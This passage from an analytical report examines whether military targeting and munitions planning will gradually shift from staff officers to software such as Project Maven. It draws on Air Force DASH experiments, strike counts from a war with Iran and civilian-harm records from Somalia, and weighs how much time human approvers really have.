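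The scores also depend on the assumption that dropping the check makes an army noticeably faster. In a 72-hour planning cycle, a 40-minute review of the plan takes less than 1% of the time. If software cuts everything else to 20 minutes, the same review takes two-thirds of the hour and becomes the obvious thing to cut. This is probably the best reason to expect one step to lead to another, because speeding up one part of the work makes whatever people still do look like the bottleneck.

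Those who stress rivalry usually have short decision cycles in mind. The American Security Project, a Washington policy group, writes, "Human loops are vulnerable; digital loops are fast and flexible." Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that she imagines a future war in which both sides use AI "faster than humans can think". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that targeting might already be heading that way.

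### A battery over five years

A hypothetical artillery battery shows how the premises work together. Its software pairs each target with a gun and a type of shell. People other than the battery's fire direction officer approve the targets throughout. Of every 1,000 pairings, 20 are bad, such as those that use the wrong shell or a gun that a more important target needed. The last column shows how many bad pairings get past the officer.

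| Year | What the officer does | Reason for the change | Bad pairings that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works out her own pairing, then compares it with the software's | The battery is trying out the software | 4 |
| 2 | Reads the software's pairing, then approves or changes it | The two pairings nearly always agreed | 12 |
| 3 | Approves pairings in lists of ten | Approving them singly held up the guns | 18 |
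| 4 | Has 30 seconds to veto a list, which otherwise goes ahead | Targets moved away while lists waited for her | 19 |
| 5 | Sets limits, within which the software pairs without her | She had vetoed almost nothing | 20 |

The limits in year 5 allow only common types of shell, exclude targets within 500 metres of a listed building, and cap use at a tenth of the battery's stock per day. Anything outside these limits still goes to the officer. To keep the comparison fair, the table counts only pairings that would fall within them.

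Half of the total increase comes in year 2, although the officer's formal authority hasn't changed. She still approves every pairing, but she no longer works out her own answer first. When the battery replaces her approval with a veto in year 4, only one more bad pairing gets through, because by then she is catching very few. The same is true when it removes the veto in year 5. Both changes look small because her approval had already become a formality.

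A commander who compares each year only with the one before will see little to worry about after year 3, even though five times as many bad pairings now get through as in year 1. Whether each transfer counts as small therefore depends on the baseline. The commander can avoid being misled by measuring every change against year 1 as well as the previous year.

The transfer may still have been a good idea. If the software improves over the five years until it makes only 4 bad pairings in 1,000, the battery does as well in year 5 as it did in year 1, and the officer has time for other work. But her having vetoed almost nothing doesn't show that the software has improved this much, because the same would happen if she had stopped checking. To find out, someone has to work out a sample of pairings independently, which is the task she gave up in year 2.

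### Small steps and stopping places

The battery's step in year 4 stands out from the others because the officer's silence then begins to count as consent, whereas before nothing fired unless she acted. This is the change from level 5 to level 6 on the scale of automation, and anyone can see it in the procedures without measuring how hard she thinks. So at least one step does offer a natural stopping place. But a rule against this step would come too late to save most of her judgement, which she lost in years 2 and 3. To protect that, a rule would have to cover how she works, perhaps by making her do one pairing in ten without seeing the software's answer.

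The claim about stopping places is more convincing for changes after year 5. The battery might cut the 500 metres to 450, then to 400, or raise the daily share of stock from a tenth to an eighth. Each change means editing one number in a settings file, and no value is an obvious place to stop.

But a line can work even if it is arbitrary. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour slows traffic, though driving at 31 is hardly different, because everyone knows the limit and somebody checks. A force could set a minimum of 300 metres and require a general's signature to go lower. A cut from 310 metres to 290 would then cross the line, even if it were no bigger than earlier cuts. The argument works only if nobody can hold such a line under pressure. The small size of the steps doesn't prove that, because it depends on how rivals and institutions behave.

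Gradual change also gives people time to notice problems and stop. The battery had four chances to stop. It might not have been able to return fully to working without the software, since an officer who arrived in year 3 has never worked out a pairing on the job. Practice without the software would keep a full return possible with modest effort.

Some of Maven's early users stopped in this way. Kraus, citing Manson's book, recounts that when Maven's developers first sent object-detection software to special operators in Somalia, in 2017, the operators found it useless and disconnected it. They later resumed using it with help from a contractor. They had stopped because the software performed badly, and a stop for that reason lasts only until the software improves. A force that wants to stop permanently needs a reason that will still apply when the software works.

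A supplier's refusal can delay a step, but a lasting limit has to bind the customer. Google declined to renew its Maven contract after its employees protested in 2018, but its algorithms stayed in use in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained the algorithms until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and ended the work. Microsoft and Amazon were willing to take Google's place. Several years later, when Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's terms, other companies, now including Google, were more willing to accept them.

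Kraus finds it hard to imagine the Pentagon turning back, "especially if the relevant laws remain permissive". This condition, like the treaty clause in the 2019 paper, makes the forecast depend on rules that governments can change.

### How far the transfer might go

The most modest version of the argument covers only routine choices, usually which weapon and platform to use and when. A force can test whether software matches its staff on these. But whether a choice is routine depends on the setting. Choosing a shell is routine in an empty field but not next to a clinic, so the software, or someone supervising it, has to recognise which case applies.

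A bolder version of the argument covers all tactical choices, including whether to strike a particular target. Its supporters need a further claim, such as that software will match people at judgement as well as calculation. They would then have to say who decides whether the software's judgements are right. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* quotes US Marine Corps doctrine that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation", but still predicts that the search for fast, reliable options will remove people from many steps.

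Alternatively, they could accept that software will judge worse than people and claim that its speed will make up for it. That is believable for a ship facing a salvo of missiles, but much less so for an attack on a bridge, which can wait until tomorrow.

In the most ambitious version of the argument, machines take over tactical choices first and strategic ones later. Common Dreams (2020) reports that some US strategists argue machines are becoming essential at senior command levels, because sensors produce too much information and battles that once took days or weeks could be over in hours or even minutes. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* points out that this would be new, since people went on making all the decisions even after the stirrup, firearms and the atomic bomb changed war.

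Someone can consistently welcome the automation of tactical choices and expect strategic ones to stay human. On this view, software takes over tedious work and gives commanders more time to think about what the war is for. The argument's premises are weaker for strategic decisions. A battery makes thousands of pairings a year, so it can compare the software with its officers. A government might decide whether to enter a war once in a decade, each time in different circumstances, so it has no comparable record. It also usually has more than 30 seconds to decide, and the law assigns the decision to particular people.

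The weak point in this view is that tactical automation can settle a strategic question without anyone delegating it to a machine. If two hostile armies on a border both set their guns to return fire automatically, one false alarm could start a battle that neither government chose. Feldman and colleagues have a similar worry, that commanders may have to switch on an always-on system before hostilities begin, which makes activating it an extremely consequential decision in itself.

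### Whether it will happen and whether it should

Someone can accept the forecast without thinking the transfer is good. Adams thinks the transfer is probably unavoidable and may be unwelcome. Feldman and colleagues expect it unless states agree otherwise, and say that for AI weapons "the only winning move is not to play". They also want research on such weapons to continue, because other countries are pursuing them.

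Some people who worked on Maven are much more enthusiastic. One team member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot and that "The machine can't be worse than a human." He may be right about that incident, but the second claim is false as a general rule, since Patriot's software mistook two allied aircraft for missiles in 2003. Another team member blamed delays to Maven for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in a US drone strike in Kabul. That claim can't be tested, but better detection could plausibly save lives in such cases. It could also lead commanders to order more strikes, as Kraus notes, so the effect on total civilian deaths is unclear.

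A person can also reject the forecast but still want the transfer. An engineer might believe software would choose shells better than tired officers do, but expect armies to refuse it out of habit.

The two questions affect each other in one way. An army that believes its rivals are certain to automate has a stronger reason to automate first, and its rivals can reason the same way. Donahue's remark about adversaries could help bring about the situation it describes, even if no adversary had yet chosen to automate.

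### What would count against each premise

1. *Software comes to match staff.* Experienced planners would keep beating it in blind comparisons on realistic cases, with mixed weapons and missing data, and newer versions would not close the gap.
2. *Each transfer is small and separately justified.* A force would take a large step by order, or settle in advance how far the whole series may go. The Pentagon's decision to put Maven at the centre of its plans comes close to a large step, although it left open which recommendations a person may accept unchecked.
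3. *Rivals penalise whoever waits.* In exercises, the side that kept a human check would do as well as the side that dropped it. Rivals who could drop the check and chose to keep it would also be evidence.
4. *Approval shrinks to a formality.* Staff would catch most of the bad recommendations that testers had planted, on busy days and after months of use. The rate at which they accept recommendations can't settle this. An officer told Manson that he agreed with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept.", which sounds like a rubber stamp, but an attentive officer would also accept nearly everything if the software were nearly always right. A commentator for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, fears that software of this kind gives operators "the illusion of control" by restricting them to pre-programmed options. Planted errors wouldn't reveal that problem unless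 the testers also checked whether staff noticed good options that the software had left out.
5. *There is no natural stopping place.* A force would stay at one step for many years although the next was cheap, technically ready and already in use by its rivals. The US Army's changes to Patriot after 2003 are partial evidence, since it gave crews a larger role but kept the automatic mode.

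## Do machines plan as well as staff officers?

The first premise of the step-by-step argument is that software comes to match staff officers on routine choices. In US Air Force experiments, prototype software has proposed plans far faster than people, with about as many mistakes or fewer. But the Air Force judged these tests itself, and results from real wars are much harder to interpret.

### Three experiments in Las Vegas

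In 2025 the Air Force ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each lasted about two weeks. Teams of programmers built software for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft during a fight, and tested it in a simulated conflict.

The first took place in April, with American and Canadian battle managers and five teams of programmers, four of them from companies. The software had to help the battle managers decide which actions against something on the battlefield were possible, permitted and desirable. According to an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools and then through similar ones with the new software. They decided seven times faster on average with the software. It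 also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had managed alone, and its errors were "on par" with theirs. Because the battle managers used the software second, practice may explain some of the improvement in speed, but probably not most of it.

The second experiment, in July, came closest to munitions planning because it involved choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a given target. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That is about 400 times as many plans per minute.

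Some of those plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team running the experiments, told reporters that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". One plan, he said, used infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* also reports this example. An officer could easily miss this mistake, because the weapon suits the target and only the weather rules it out. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks.

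The official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), was more positive. It put the software's accuracy on par with that of humans and reported that adjusting one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. This is compatible with what Claude told reporters, because people's plans can be unworkable too. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes the final contest as between people alone and people with software. But most of the published figures are for the software alone, so they don't show how many of its bad plans the people caught.

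Extra plans help only if someone can tell the good ones from the bad. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Suppose an officer sees three plans from a tool whose plans work 70% of the time. If the plans fail independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one works, but an officer who picks at random still has only a 70% chance of choosing a good one. The plans may also fail together. If the software ignores clouds, for example, all three may depend on infrared, which clouds can block.

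The third experiment, in September, gave the software its best result. Seven teams, six of them from companies, worked with American, Canadian and British operators on complete courses of action, which set out who does what, with which supporting aircraft and in what order. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took less than a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid" 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the people's plans.

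### What the 97% and the 48% compare

The Air Force, which had commissioned the experiment and wanted the project to succeed, judged the plans itself. A comparison by outside judges who didn't know who wrote each plan would be more convincing, but the published accounts don't mention one.

The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% is for the people as a group. Choosing the best tool after seeing the scores tends to overstate how good it is. If seven tools each had a true rate of 80% and each submitted 30 plans, the best would score about 90% on average by luck alone. Luck of this kind can't explain the gap between 97% and 48%, but it is a reason to want the other tools' scores.

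In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave several more caveats. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. Besides planning an air strike, the operators had to protect a drifting Navy ship and investigate a strange electromagnetic signal. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They had an hour to solve the problems, using unclassified stand-ins for the systems and data they knew.

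The human planners and the software received the same kind of briefing, about 20 pages of documents that included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of how likely each missile or jammer was to succeed. People forgot or misremembered some of it. The software retained it all, but the company behind the 97% tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form that its software could use. The result therefore partly reflects the work of the people who prepared the data, and the time of less than a minute presumably excludes that work.

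The test is still useful despite these conditions, because wars produce unfamiliar problems that staff have to solve under stress, and software that works well when people are overwhelmed would be valuable. But the step-by-step argument starts with routine choices, which staff have practised most. The third experiment tested people where they were weakest. In the second, which was closer to routine work, the software was only as accurate as they were.

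The third experiment also doesn't show that the developers had fixed the problem with clouds. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield or a delay. A tool could score 97% in that setting without accounting for which weapons can find their targets through cloud.

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the project's model for producing a plan that a force can carry out. If software did all 13 steps and got each right 97% of the time, independently, it would complete the sequence without a mistake only about 67% of the time. People could catch some of the mistakes along the way. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, used the software this way and described some of its outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation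 to build on.

The experiments probably underestimate what a longer programme could achieve, since the tools were hurried prototypes from 2025. The results make it plausible that software can match staff at proposing options, at least when someone has prepared the data. The experiments didn't test the software against experienced planners working on familiar problems with their own systems.

### Twenty people and two thousand

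Supporters of Maven often cite a more dramatic comparison from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). Probasco writes that the XVIII Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, showed it could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which drew on more than 2,000. Many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in US military history. The corps practised with Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets.

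Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. These methods suited her subject, which was how the corps and its suppliers built the software, but they are a weaker basis for comparing two targeting cells 20 years apart. The 2003 cell worked in a war, against an enemy who could hide and shoot back, while the corps was exercising.

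The staff numbers may not cover the same work either. The figure of 20 covers only the targeting cell, but at least 21 companies helped develop the software, and their engineers kept improving it between exercises. When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they went back to the developers to improve it. A fair count would include a share of those developers and whoever did the equivalent work in 2003. Maven might still need far fewer people, since much of the older cell's labour went into moving data by hand, but the ratio might not be 100 to 1.

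The wording has also grown stronger. In 2024 it was that the corps had matched the older cell's performance in exercises. In their 2026 study, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that 20 people "accomplished targeting work that had required 2,000", and they use "20 do the work of 2,000" as a benchmark for other kinds of planning.

Even a perfect count would measure only output per person. Suppose two cells each plan 100 strikes a day, one with 20 people and the other with 2,000 (the strike and error figures are invented). The small cell plans 5 strikes per person and the large one 0.05, a ratio of 100 to 1. That ratio stays the same if the small cell chooses the wrong weapon ten times a day and the large one twice. Cutting a reviewer who catches mistakes would raise output per person, because the cell would plan the same number of strikes with fewer people.

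Army leaders want firing units in the corps to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. To know whether the units had reached that goal, the leaders would need to count the decisions and check a sample of them against later evidence or an independent judgement.

Maven's record in the war with Iran also consists mostly of counts. CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and calls this ten times what was possible before. After three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed. The size of the opening attack also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were in the region and how many targets analysts had prepared beforehand. The counts don't show how many targets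 were worth a weapon, or how often a cheaper weapon would have been enough.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The journalist Namir Shabibi looked for Maven's effect on civilians in older wars, in an analysis that the monitoring group Airwars and the news site The Intercept published together in November 2026. One version reports that civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). The other adds that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate (Shabibi, 2026, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*).

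Maven is one of several possible explanations for the rise in harm, but neither that rise nor the lack of evidence for a benefit shows that Maven caused deaths. The lack of evidence is the easier finding to defend, because it requires only that advocates have not shown a benefit.

Drawing on Katrina Manson's book, Shabibi writes that Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017, at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were based. The number of strikes that used its algorithms remains classified, so outsiders can compare the periods before and after Maven arrived but not the strikes with and without it. The arrival date also doesn't reliably show when the software was in use, because the special operators who first received it there disconnected it for a time.

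Around the same time, Donald Trump, whose first term began in January 2017, relaxed the rules on targeting, and attacks in Somalia then tripled, according to The Intercept (2025). Counts of civilian casualties also rose in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen. Iraq and Syria can't serve as a comparison group without Maven, because Maven arrived there in the same month as in Somalia.

More frequent strikes alone could account for a large rise in civilian deaths. Common Dreams cites a count of 48 US air strikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight years in office, or six a year, and 63 in 2019. If each strike had carried the same risk to civilians, more than ten times as many would have died in 2019 as in an average year under Obama.

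Dividing deaths by strikes only partly separates the software's effect from the effect of changed rules. Suppose a force carries out 10 strikes in one year and kills 5 civilians, then carries out 30 the next year and kills 12. Deaths more than double, while deaths per strike fall from 0.5 to 0.4. If new rules caused the extra strikes, the software might have made each strike safer. But if the software caused them, by finding targets that analysts would have missed, the extra deaths are partly its effect, and the rate per strike doesn't show this. Looser rules could also have raised the rate by permitting strikes with more civilians nearby.

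The numbers are also small. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* counts between 91 and 167 civilian deaths from 37 incidents over almost 19 years, or about two incidents a year. With a steady average of two, chance alone would produce four or more incidents in about one year out of seven. US forces have confirmed only five deaths, from five incidents, so the official figures leave almost nothing to analyse.

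A before-and-after comparison therefore can't separate the software's effect from that of the policy or the tempo. A better design would compare strikes made with and without Maven's help in the same country, in the same months and under the same rules. The armed forces would have to record which strikes Maven helped with, and they may not do so. When Airwars asked about a strike that killed someone named Abdul-Rahman, Central Command first replied that there was no indication of AI in the targeting process. It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among the 85 that Maven had helped with in February 2024. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not investigate the technology behind the choice of target.

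Shabibi also describes a strike in which the software's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. He told NPR they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

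If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander misjudged what the vehicle was doing and whether to attack it. Without the better detection, he would not have had that choice.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. Iran has said the strike killed 168 children aged seven to twelve, Al-Monitor reports. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to Air Force Times, it had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had a website and was active on social media.

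Central Command found in a preliminary assessment that US intelligence maps did not show that the building had become a school. The Arms Control Association summarises this assessment in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* and says the school was on an "AI-generated target list". But it also quotes officials who told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". The association treats the failure to update the maps as the most likely cause.

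Forty-six Democratic senators demanded an explanation of the strike. Then, on 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. An NPR broadcast that month, which Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role* reproduces, described Maven's role as unconfirmed and still under investigation.

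According to these findings, the strike resulted from outdated intelligence, and Maven's role is unresolved. The strike is therefore not evidence that software plans better or worse than staff.

### Which parts of the job suit software

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that allocation suits software but weaponeering still needs experienced people, and the little evidence there is fits that view. The plan to use infrared weapons in cloud was a weaponeering mistake. Assignment algorithms would not have caught it, because they take the chance of success as given. If the file gives a 70% chance that holds only under a clear sky, the program will base its plan on that figure even when there is cloud.

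However, this verdict rests more on analogy than on tests. The case for automating allocation relies on a comparison with delivery companies, while the case for keeping people in weaponeering relies on the authors' professional judgement. DASH provides some evidence against that judgement. If one adjustment could raise a tool's validity from 70% to more than 90%, at least some of what experienced people know can be added to the program once somebody notices that it is missing.

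Noticing an algorithm's errors is the harder part. The soldiers who saw theirs getting worse in changing weather noticed because they had a sense of what it should find. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command and control programmes, argued at a September 2025 conference covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine that narrow uses of AI are safer because operators still have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like. Once software does most of the weaponeering, fewer people will develop that intuition.

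Writing orders is the easiest part of planning to hand over to a machine. The Modern War Institute describes an Army brigade staff who had been planning for twelve hours when an officer put on a headset and talked through their defensive plan for 20 minutes. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a correctly formatted first draft of the order. The tool saved the staff a good deal of typing, but they had made the plan themselves.

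Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see access to data as a bigger obstacle than the software. Besides the pilots' qualifications, which only the squadron has on file, they mention a ship that reports half its launch cells have stopped working. A planner then needs to know which types of Tomahawk missile are in the cells that still work.

The Pentagon has been trying to fix this since its strategy review 20 years ago called for common data standards. A 2021 memorandum pressed for data sharing again, and in January 2026 the defense secretary ordered every part of the department to make its data available to AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report real progress on sharing intelligence and the locations of friendly units, but little on ammunition, trucks, spare parts or pilots' qualifications. The units that hold this information worry that outsiders will misunderstand it or find errors in it. Mikolic-Torreira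 and Probasco consider these concerns reasonable, but would rather the units helped connect the data than withheld it.

DASH supports them on this point. The winning tool was the one whose developers had cleaned up the briefing documents beforehand. In a war the documents keep changing, and a program that worked well on a tidy spreadsheet may do badly when the next one is half-finished. Models can also fail without warning. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of an image classifier trained on sharp pictures but given only blurred ones in combat, and note that classifiers can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

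Software is therefore likely to match staff officers sooner where someone has already connected the data. Army artillery is ahead of air planning because Maven already has the data on the targets and guns.

### Cheap predictions and human judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (*International Security*, 2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue that AI makes people more important in war. They treat machine learning as a way to make prediction easier, where prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing. A decision also needs data to predict from, judgement about which outcomes matter and how much, and someone or something to act. When prediction becomes easier, these other ingredients become more valuable, much as cheaper printers increase the demand for ink.

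A simple model shows how this works. Suppose a program estimates the probability $p$ that a vehicle belongs to the enemy. Destroying an enemy vehicle brings a benefit $B$, and hitting a civilian one does harm $C$. An attack is worthwhile on average if

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

The program supplies $p$, but it can't work out $B$ or $C$ from pictures of vehicles. If a commander considers the harm nine times as important as the benefit, she should attack only when $p$ is above 90%. If she considers it four times as important, the threshold drops to 80%.

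Suppose the software finds 1,000 vehicles a day, with probabilities spread evenly between 50% and 100%. A threshold of 90% permits 200 attacks, about 10 of which hit civilians. Lowering it to 80% permits 400 attacks, about 40 of which hit civilians. With only ten vehicles a day, the same change would permit two more attacks. The commander's judgement in setting the threshold therefore matters more when the software finds more vehicles.

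Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to do best where the data are good and the judgement is clear. Many commercial uses meet both conditions, but war often meets neither, because enemies hide and deceive, situations are new, and people on the same side disagree about aims. They therefore expect armed forces that rely on AI to face uncertainty and internal friction, and enemies to attack the data and judgement it depends on.

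A supporter of the step-by-step argument can accept nearly all of this. The ratio of harm to benefit is a single number, which the commander can set each morning along with any limits. The software can then apply them 1,000 times without further input from her. Her judgement has become more valuable, as Goldfarb and Lindsay predict, but she exercises it only once a day, and fewer people exercise judgement at all because the officers who used to assess each vehicle have other jobs.

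This reply works only as far as people can state their judgement in advance. A ratio of nine to one treats all civilian vehicles alike, although the commander would probably accept less risk to a school bus than to an empty lorry. She can add rules for buses, ambulances and lorries carrying refugees, but only for cases that she or her staff have thought of. A ban on attacks near schools would not have protected the school in Minab if the software had relied on the same outdated maps.

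A force could measure how much judgement can go into presets. After setting her values and limits, the commander could review 100 of the resulting choices, with full details and plenty of time, and mark those she would change. The presets would have captured most of what she wanted if she changed only two and neither was serious, but not if she changed 20 or if one of the two involved a school. The organisers of DASH already give both sides a written statement of the commander's intent, so they could add this test with little extra work by asking the commander which of the "viable" plans she would order.

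## Does the pace leave people a real part in the decision?

A force can let software write its plans and still leave the decisions to people, provided the people who approve the plans have time to think and use that time. According to the step-by-step argument, this won't last, because rivals exploit delay and approval becomes a formality. The best recent test is the US war against Iran, where Katrina Manson told Hendrix the United States was using Maven on a larger scale than ever before.

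### Targets struck and targets processed

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, which began on 28 February 2026. The total passed 5,500 by 11 March, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, and 13,000 after 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. These totals imply about 400 targets a day until 11 March and a little under 300 a day after that. CSIS estimated 300 to 500 a day once the campaign settled after three weeks, Newsmax reports. The figures are rounded, so the small mismatch with the CSIS estimate doesn't mean much.

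Maven can process far more targets than this. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson puts its capacity at about 1,000 a day before the system included large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. If both the capacity and the strike counts are right, the number of targets US forces hit was about a fifth of Maven's daily capacity on the first day and no more than a tenth later on. The totals don't show whether the rest of the capacity went unused, people rejected many of the candidates, or there were too few aircraft and bombs.

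Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* gives a much higher figure of up to 1,000 nominations an hour, which would be 24,000 a day. That figure may have been confused with the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour.

According to Kraus, the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to pass 267 possible targets to Ukraine on its busiest day in 2022. US forces themselves struck nearly four times as many targets on the opening day over Iran, but Manson told Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that the first day's count was "not exclusively down to AI".

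### How long is an approval?

One person who approved 1,000 targets in a day, working all 24 hours, could spend about 86 seconds on each. Ten people on duty at all times could spend about 14 minutes on each, but this would require 30 people working eight-hour shifts.

| Targets per day | Time for each, one approver | Time for each, ten approvers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.8 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 500 | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes |
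| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 2.9 minutes |

The last row would apply only if people had to approve everything Maven can process. The public record doesn't include how many people approved targets in this war, so any row could be far from what happened.

Daily averages also hide the busiest hours. Suppose ten approvers take ten minutes per target, so together they can handle 60 an hour, or 1,440 a day. If 500 of a day's 1,000 targets arrive in the first three hours, the approvers will get through 180 and leave 320 waiting. If the other 500 arrive evenly over the rest of the day, the queue will take almost nine hours to clear. Some of those targets will have moved by then, and because everyone in the room can see the queue, the approvers may feel pressure to hurry.

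None of this measures how long people spent on review, because many of the targets were probably on a list before the war began. Analysts could have studied an air base for months, and lawyers could have approved an attack on it weeks earlier. On the day of the attack, someone would only have had to confirm that nothing had changed.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in an interview replayed by Democracy Now! that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months. In the war with Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours a day, each target got about five minutes. Working the same hours, the 2003 planners would have spent more than 100 person-hours on each target. Sankar is promoting his company's product, and he didn't say which tasks he was counting.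 Other people may have identified the targets and checked them for civilians. But if his comparison is even roughly right, preparing targets before a war no longer means that people spend long on them.

Not all the targets had been prepared in advance. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that many of the targets in Iran would have been on the move, and that some may have been dynamic targets. An average review time would hide these cases. As an invented example, suppose 900 of 1,000 targets each had two hours of review before the war, and the other 100 each had ten minutes on the day. The average would be 109 minutes, but mistakes would be more likely among the 100 targets that had ten minutes.

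### Too little time or too few people

Whether speed forces a commander to delegate depends on where the shortage comes from. Suppose $A$ approvers are on duty for a period $T$, during which $N$ targets arrive evenly, and each target is worth attacking only for a time $W$ after it appears. The longest review that each target can have is

$$t = \min\left(W,\ \frac{A\,T}{N}\right)$$

With ten approvers on duty around the clock and 1,000 targets a day, each target can get about 14 minutes of review. Doubling the approvers or halving the targets would allow about 29 minutes. Staffing is the only limit for a bridge, which will still be there tomorrow. A missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes can get at most ten minutes of review, however many approvers there are. For a missile that will hit a ship in 40 seconds, the limit is 40 seconds minus the time an interceptor needs to reach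 it. More staff could divide a salvo among themselves, but they could not extend that limit, which is why Aegis and Patriot have automatic modes.

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, by Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), makes a similar distinction between inherent and induced shortages of time. Its example of an inherent shortage is nuclear early warning, where a missile usually lands within 30 minutes of launch. Supporters of AI hope that faster detection will give leaders more time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that a false alarm would be so dangerous that people would have to check the AI's answer. If the software saved four minutes and the check took five, leaders would have one minute less than before.

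Their induced case is Israel's bombing of Gaza. It relies on reports in +972 Magazine and Local Call, which cite anonymous intelligence sources. The sources said that software raised target production from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. One source said the work was "like a factory". Another used a system called Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants, and reported spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was male.

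An officer told the same reporters that there were always another 36,000 targets waiting. Ten approvers working around the clock could have spent about 14 minutes on each of those 36,000 people and finished in 36 days. Fourteen minutes may well be too little for a decision to kill someone, but it is more than 40 times as long as 20 seconds. If the accounts are accurate, commanders could have allowed longer reviews by assigning more staff or accepting fewer strikes.

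The war with Iran had both kinds of shortage. Mobile launchers can disappear quickly. In one case from Ukraine that Manson describes, Ukrainian forces hit a launcher 18 minutes after the Americans identified it. There is also an argument for hitting fixed sites before the enemy can use them. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 10 March that Iran's ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90% and its drone attacks by 83% since the start of the war. Iran may have been saving missiles, but US strikes could plausibly account for much of the fall.

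This argument gets weaker as the campaign goes on and the urgent targets run out. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Central Command's Admiral Cooper told Washington in July that the target list was mostly exhausted. The war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. A force that runs out of targets before it wins would probably have lost little by spending another day reviewing the less urgent ones.

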